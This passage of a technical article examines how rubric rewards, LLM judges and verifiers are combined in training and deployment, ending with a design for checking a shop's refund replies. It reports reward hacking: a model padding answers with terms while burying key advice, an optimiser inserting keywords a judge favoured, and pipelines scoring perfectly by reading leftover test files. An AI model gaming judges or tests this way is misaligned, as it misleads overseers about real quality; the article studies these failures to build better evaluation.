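| Curt, ten days | 1 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
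| Charming, three days | 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The weighted sum is higher for the charming draft, which is the wrong one. The difference is only 0.02, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of just these two drafts the charming one gets an advantage of +1 and the curt one gets −1. With the gate, the curt draft gets +1 instead.

The shop could fix this example by giving accuracy more than half of the marks. But with five requirements, each one has to outweigh style on its own, for example with 18% for each requirement and 10% for style. Even then, if every draft is wrong, the sum still ranks them, and the pipeline sends the customer the best-written one. A gate would reject them all, so the pipeline would have to try again or hand the case to a person.

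If every draft in a GRPO group fails a gate, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them, whereas a sum of the scores would give partial credit. When a gate wrongly rejects a good reply, the other scores can't make up for it, and these errors add up across several gates, as they do across the items of a checklist. A gate should therefore test only for faults that make a reply unusable, and use an evaluator that rarely rejects good replies.

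*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate that allows for some doubt by tolerating one partly met essential criterion. The reward falls to zero if an answer only partly meets two essential criteria or fails one. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends setting the judge's score to zero whenever a fixed check fails, and having the judge's prompt repeat every rule the check enforces. Otherwise the judge may give partial credit to an output that can't run.

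### The same criteria, added up differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse (2026)* tested how much the method of combination matters in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They then measured coverage, which is the score on criteria of the kind used in training, and appropriateness, which is the score on criteria that doctors had written and training never used. (A language model applied both sets.)

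| How training combined the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups where all must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Everything rewritten as a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

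The model trained on the weighted sum wrote about 10,900 characters in response to only "My baby has a fever". The response failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that it shouldn't bury the advice to seek care.

The researchers found this incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the weighted sum changed. Naming a relevant medical item without discussing it raised the sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. An answer could therefore omit the key advice, mention an extra term and score higher. When the same criteria had to be met together in groups, naming the item did not raise the score.

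Halving the length limit, changing the weights and using a different judge didn't remove the damage. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing their wording, so that part of the loss came from adding up their separate scores. Using a single group did no better, even though it left no group scores to add. This counts against the paper's explanation that much of the remaining loss comes from adding the groups' scores. Gaps in the criteria probably explain some of it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes a similar decline to such gaps.

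Giving partial credit within each group led to an appropriateness of 36.3, about the same as all-or-nothing groups, so the results don't show that a strict gate is best. With everything in one group, about two thirds of the GRPO groups had identical rewards, and the model learned nothing from them. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) offers stronger support for gates. Its rubric worked better as a test for accepting or rejecting groups of answers than as points added to the reward. With the added points, a model meant to revise paragraphs learned to leave them unchanged.

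### RedNote's gated reward

The Chinese social platform RedNote trained the model that answers its users' searches with a softer gate. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, divide their criteria into must-haves, such as factual grounding and format, and qualities that make an answer more useful, such as putting the main point first. The reward is

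$$R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + \delta}{1 + \delta}\right)^{1/m} \times U$$

where s₁ to s_m are the must-have scores, from 0 to 1, and U is a weighted average of the usefulness scores. The small constant δ, set at 0.01, stops a single zero from wiping out the reward and makes training more stable.

It also makes the gate weaker than it looks. There are nine must-have criteria, so an answer that completely fails one and is perfect on the rest keeps (0.01/1.01)^(1/9), or 60%, of its usefulness score. If its usefulness is 1, it beats an answer that fully meets all nine criteria but has a usefulness of 0.5. Failing two criteria leaves 36%. With only three must-haves, one failure would leave 21%, so each criterion added to the list reduces the penalty for failing any one of them. LLM judges score seven of the nine, so the gate is only as reliable as those judges.

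Wu and colleagues compared the gate with a weighted sum of the same scores, using their own reward system to grade the results, and the gate did better overall. Factual grounding rose from 0.918 before reinforcement learning to 0.971 with the sum and 0.984 with the gate. Use of evidence rose from 0.581 to 0.586 with the sum and 0.709 with the gate. By the end of training, the sum had also improved every must-have category and was slightly ahead of the gate on basic quality, although Wu and colleagues describe it as trading must-haves for usefulness.

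In a live test, each version served 10% of the traffic. With the new model, the share of sessions in which a user stayed on the answer for more than five seconds rose by 1.03%, and users searched again immediately 2.81% less often. Severe failures remained rare in daily human audits. The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning, so the test supports the training as a whole but can't isolate the gate's effect. A confident wrong answer could also hold a reader for five seconds. For example, the old model attributed a succulent's fungal disease to bacteria and recommended antibiotics, and the reader would have had to try the treatment to discover the mistake.

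### Second opinions

When an evaluator makes most of its mistakes in one direction, a second evaluator can re-examine only the verdicts in that direction. For example, rule-based maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so the second evaluator can re-examine just the answers they reject.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. Two language models re-examined the rejections, and both accepted about 87,000 of them. People checked 200 of these and found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was a difference in language, such as an answer written partly in words. In training, these errors wasted many of the harder questions. Early on, the rule-based checker found no correct answer among the eight attempts for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% for the language models.

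TinyV is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that the training program calls only when the rule checker rejects an answer. It replies "True" or "False" without writing out its reasoning, and adds about 6% to the cost of training. On 250 problems with hard-to-check answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.64% after training with the rule checker alone and 68.68% after training with both. On three other maths tests, adding TinyV changed scores by between −1.2 and +1.0 points. The researchers had selected training questions on which the rule checker was known to fail, and a language model graded the hard-to-check problems. TinyV is therefore useful mainly where the rules are weak, so it makes sense to measure how often they fail before adding it.

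A second opinion can also make an evaluator worse. Let a₁ and b₁ be the first evaluator's false positive and false negative rates, and a₂ and b₂ the second's, measured on the answers the first rejects. The combined rates are

$$a = a_1 + (1 - a_1)\,a_2 \qquad b = b_1 b_2$$

Having an LLM verifier re-examine the rule checker's rejections can weaken the signal. If the verifier made errors at the rates Gupta and Joshi report for MATH-500, false negatives would fall from 10.4% to 1.7%, but false positives would rise from zero to 33.6%. J, which measures the strength of the signal, would drop from 0.896 to 0.647. Adding the verifier would raise J only if it accepted fewer than about 8.7% of wrong answers.

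Using the LLM judge only on answers that the rule-based check rejects gives little protection against reward hacking, because those include nearly all the wrong answers. The tuned verifier that collapsed in Huang and colleagues' experiments was used this way. *StudyBench* avoids the risk by keeping its judge out of training, whereas *SearchArt* accepts it.

For refund replies, the shop should do the opposite and have its judge re-examine the replies that the program accepts, because sending a wrong reply does more harm than rewriting a good one.

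### A prompt optimiser that can overrule its judge

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of automatic prompt rewriting for contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. The system, called PROCTOR, gives fixed checks authority over language models. Each round works like this:

1. A coordinating agent runs the current prompt on a set of training cases.
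2. A language model called the Critic explains the failures, but may not write any prompt text.
3. A second model, the Optimizer, drafts a small change to the prompt.
4. Fixed checks reject the change if it normally contains more than two edits or one new example, tells the pipeline to read files or run commands, or breaks the required format.
5. A third model, the Teacher, judges whether the change is general, concise and workable.
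6. The coordinating agent applies the change, runs the cases again, and undoes it if the pass rate has fallen.

The Teacher can reject a change that passed the fixed checks, but it can't approve one that failed them. This order also uses the fewest tokens. In one run with 100 cases, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases used about 45 million.

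Much of the design responds to failures in earlier versions. In one case, the program was rewriting the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, so the scoring program filled in a default of 3 for everything. Because the human ratings were mostly moderate, the constant 3 lowered the average error against them from 0.96 to 0.92. The broken prompt therefore beat the original, and only a human audit caught the problem.

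In another case, a judge checked whether a pipeline had given the right reasons for flagging a contract clause. After finding that the judge favoured certain keywords, the optimiser instructed the pipeline to put them in every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the pipeline was no better at finding faulty clauses.

Some pipelines found the answers instead of working them out. One scored 100% on 47 contract cases when it had access to files left over from earlier tests, but 68.1% without them. The cheating was discovered because one of the 47 cases had a faulty reference answer that no genuine analysis could produce. Wahi now deliberately includes such cases so that a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

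### Six attempts to improve a judge

Wahi also tried to bring the code judge closer to reference ratings of 54 code directories:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
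| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a related fault in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Only the last change, having the model write its reasons before the score, clearly helped. If the score comes first, the reasons can only justify it. Wahi reports a gain of 9.3 percentage points over round five, the worst round. The gain over the original rubric was 5.6 points, or three directories. The average error also fell, so the result is promising, and the change is easy to try. But people had rated only 15 of the directories. A model tuned to match those people rated the other 39, so most of the table measures agreement between two models.

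### What the field study can support

The test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, and most had fewer than 20. All the models came from one family, and Wahi ran each test once. The paper doesn't compare PROCTOR with an optimiser that lacks the fixed checks, so readers can't tell how much those checks improve the results. The largest suite did show a real sign that the improvement generalised, as the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases.

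The gates stopped or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds. Six of those changes had passed both the fixed checks and the Teacher's review but made the pipeline worse, in one case cutting its pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the cases was therefore at least as important as inspecting the text. The 13 also include the broken prompt with the default scores, although Wahi says the automatic gate promoted that prompt and a person caught it.

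For free-form work such as contract edits, an LLM judge produces the pass rate in step 6. A fixed program checks whether that rate has fallen, but the result still depends largely on the judge. The keyword trick would probably pass this process, because it needs only a small, well-formed edit and raises the pass rate. The Teacher might flag it, but the held-out cases wouldn't expose it, since the same judge scores them.

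Fixed checks can't correct bad labels either. A bug in the program that loaded human decisions marked some faulty contracts as acceptable, including one without required tax clauses. The optimiser then deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt to match the labels. Only someone rereading the cases could have known that the pipeline had been right. The study is good evidence that these failures happen in real use. Fixed checks take so few resources that they are worth adopting without further proof, but they don't remove the need to compare the judge's decisions with people's.

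### Stopping before the judge misleads

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, make that checking part of training. The policy trains on a cheap judge's scores for 50 steps, and an expert then grades about 100 new outputs. Training continues unless the expert's scores have fallen by a standard deviation or more, which means the policy has over-optimised against the judge. When training stops, the expert comments on fresh outputs, and a language model uses the comments to revise the judge's rubric.

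In a second version, the researchers retrain the judge on the expert's comments every few hundred steps, without waiting for a fall. They tested both versions on short stories by Qwen3-8B and research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. Training directly on the expert's scores gained 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, and the table gives each cheaper method's gain as a share of that:

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
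|---|---|---|
| Original judge, stopped at its best point | 8% | 39% |
| Judge with a revised rubric | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retrained judge | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Revising the rubric helped with stories but not with plans, and most of the benefit came from the first revision. Retraining the judge worked for both, but it needed thousands of expert grades. The expert's comments were essential, because retraining the judge on the numbers alone led the policy to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update.

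Over-optimisation was also hard to reverse in this study, so it is worth keeping a copy of the model from before over-optimisation began. The "expert" was a stronger Claude model, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with people, who are slower and may disagree with each other. Each method had only one or two runs.

### Noticing that a judge has drifted

A judge can also lose accuracy when nobody is training against it. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift and notes that it can happen even if the judge stays the same, because the cases or the company's policies change. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to detect changes in the judge itself. A developer has the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labeled outputs. If the scores change, the judge has changed, because the outputs are the same each time. But a fixed set can't show that customers have started asking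 about furniture, so the developer also needs fresh samples.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes a system at Netflix in which at least three people label each of about 300 explanations every week, and their majority verdict counts as correct. The system raises an alert if the LLM judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater. The limit is 88% if three raters score 90%, 92% and 94%, but 70% if they score 80%, 90% and 100%. Because the limit depends on the raters' scores, the judge isn't flagged for struggling with cases that people find hard too, but a poor judge can go unnoticed when the raters are inconsistent. There were no alerts during the five-week test, so Netflix hasn't yet seen how well the automatic retuning that follows an alert works in live use.

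An alert may also mean that the human raters are wrong. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), a person and the judge label each sampled conversation independently. If they disagree, a second reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasons before deciding. If agreement drops, both the raters and the judge are investigated.

### A design for the refund replies

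The shop can build its pipeline from these parts, though neither RedNote nor Netflix compared its arrangement with a simpler one in its live test. Suppose the shop sends 1,000 refund replies a week.

| Where it applies | Evaluator | What the verdict decides |
|---|---|---|
| Every draft | Program | A draft that fails never reaches a customer |
| Every draft the program accepts | LLM judge | A draft that fails goes back for revision |
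| 150 drafts a week | People | Whether the judge needs recalibration |
| Every new prompt | People, then customers | Whether the shop releases it |

The program compares the amount and the card with the order record, and rejects any reply that asks for card details. The judge reads the whole reply against the policy, because a program that only looked for "ten working days" could pass a reply that also promises the money by Thursday. The judge gives its reasons before its verdict. Judging costs about $6 per thousand drafts with GPT-6.2 Sol. If the shop wants to score tone, it should use the score only to choose among drafts that have passed both the program's checks and the judge's.

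A failed draft goes back to the model with the judge's reasons. Netflix drops the text if it still fails after three retries, which were enough to capture most of the possible improvement with its better models. The shop can't ignore a customer, so a person should write the reply if the retries fail. More retries would be risky because each one gives a wrong draft another chance to be accepted. If the judge accepts 10% of wrong drafts at random, and the model misreads the policy every time, the chance that a wrong draft gets through rises from 10% on the first attempt to 34% over four attempts.

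Each week, people label 100 sent replies and 50 drafts that the judge rejected, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sent replies show how many mistakes reach customers, and the rejected drafts show how often the judge rejects good ones. At a minute each, this takes two and a half hours. If all 100 sent replies are right, up to 3% of all sent replies could still be wrong, but four weeks without a mistake lower that limit to about 0.75%.

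A new prompt must first pass a fixed set of old cases, much as Cursor tests each version of Composer before release. People then label 200 of its fresh replies. If the shop combines their labels with the judge's verdicts, it applies a statistical correction. If the replies are at least as accurate as the old prompt's, the shop gives a random half of its customers the new version for two weeks. It counts reopened tickets and phone calls for three weeks after each reply, because a refund can take ten working days.

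The two-week customer trial can detect only a large change in reopened tickets, so it can give reason to block a release but can't prove a small improvement. The shop could measure gradual improvement by keeping a randomly chosen tenth of its customers on an older prompt with no known errors. After a year, the comparison could detect a total improvement of about 1.6 points.

Any of these events should trigger recalibration:

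- The refund policy, the judge's underlying model or the range of products changes.
- The judge changes its verdicts on several of 100 fixed, labelled replies.
- People find, say, three wrong replies among the week's 100, or decide that many of the rejected drafts were fine.
- The judge's pass rate rises after a prompt change, but the people's labels don't improve.

The shop should then stop any automatic prompt rewriting, label new replies, revise the judge and test it on labels not used in the revision. Before switching over, it can run the new judge alongside the old one without acting on the new judge's verdicts, as RedNote does, and it can keep the old judge in case the new one fails.

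Reopened tickets can also show that the rubric is incomplete. The shop should regularly read what customers write after a reply that passed every check. If many of them ask which card the money will go to, the rubric needs an item about this, even though the judge may be applying the current rubric perfectly.
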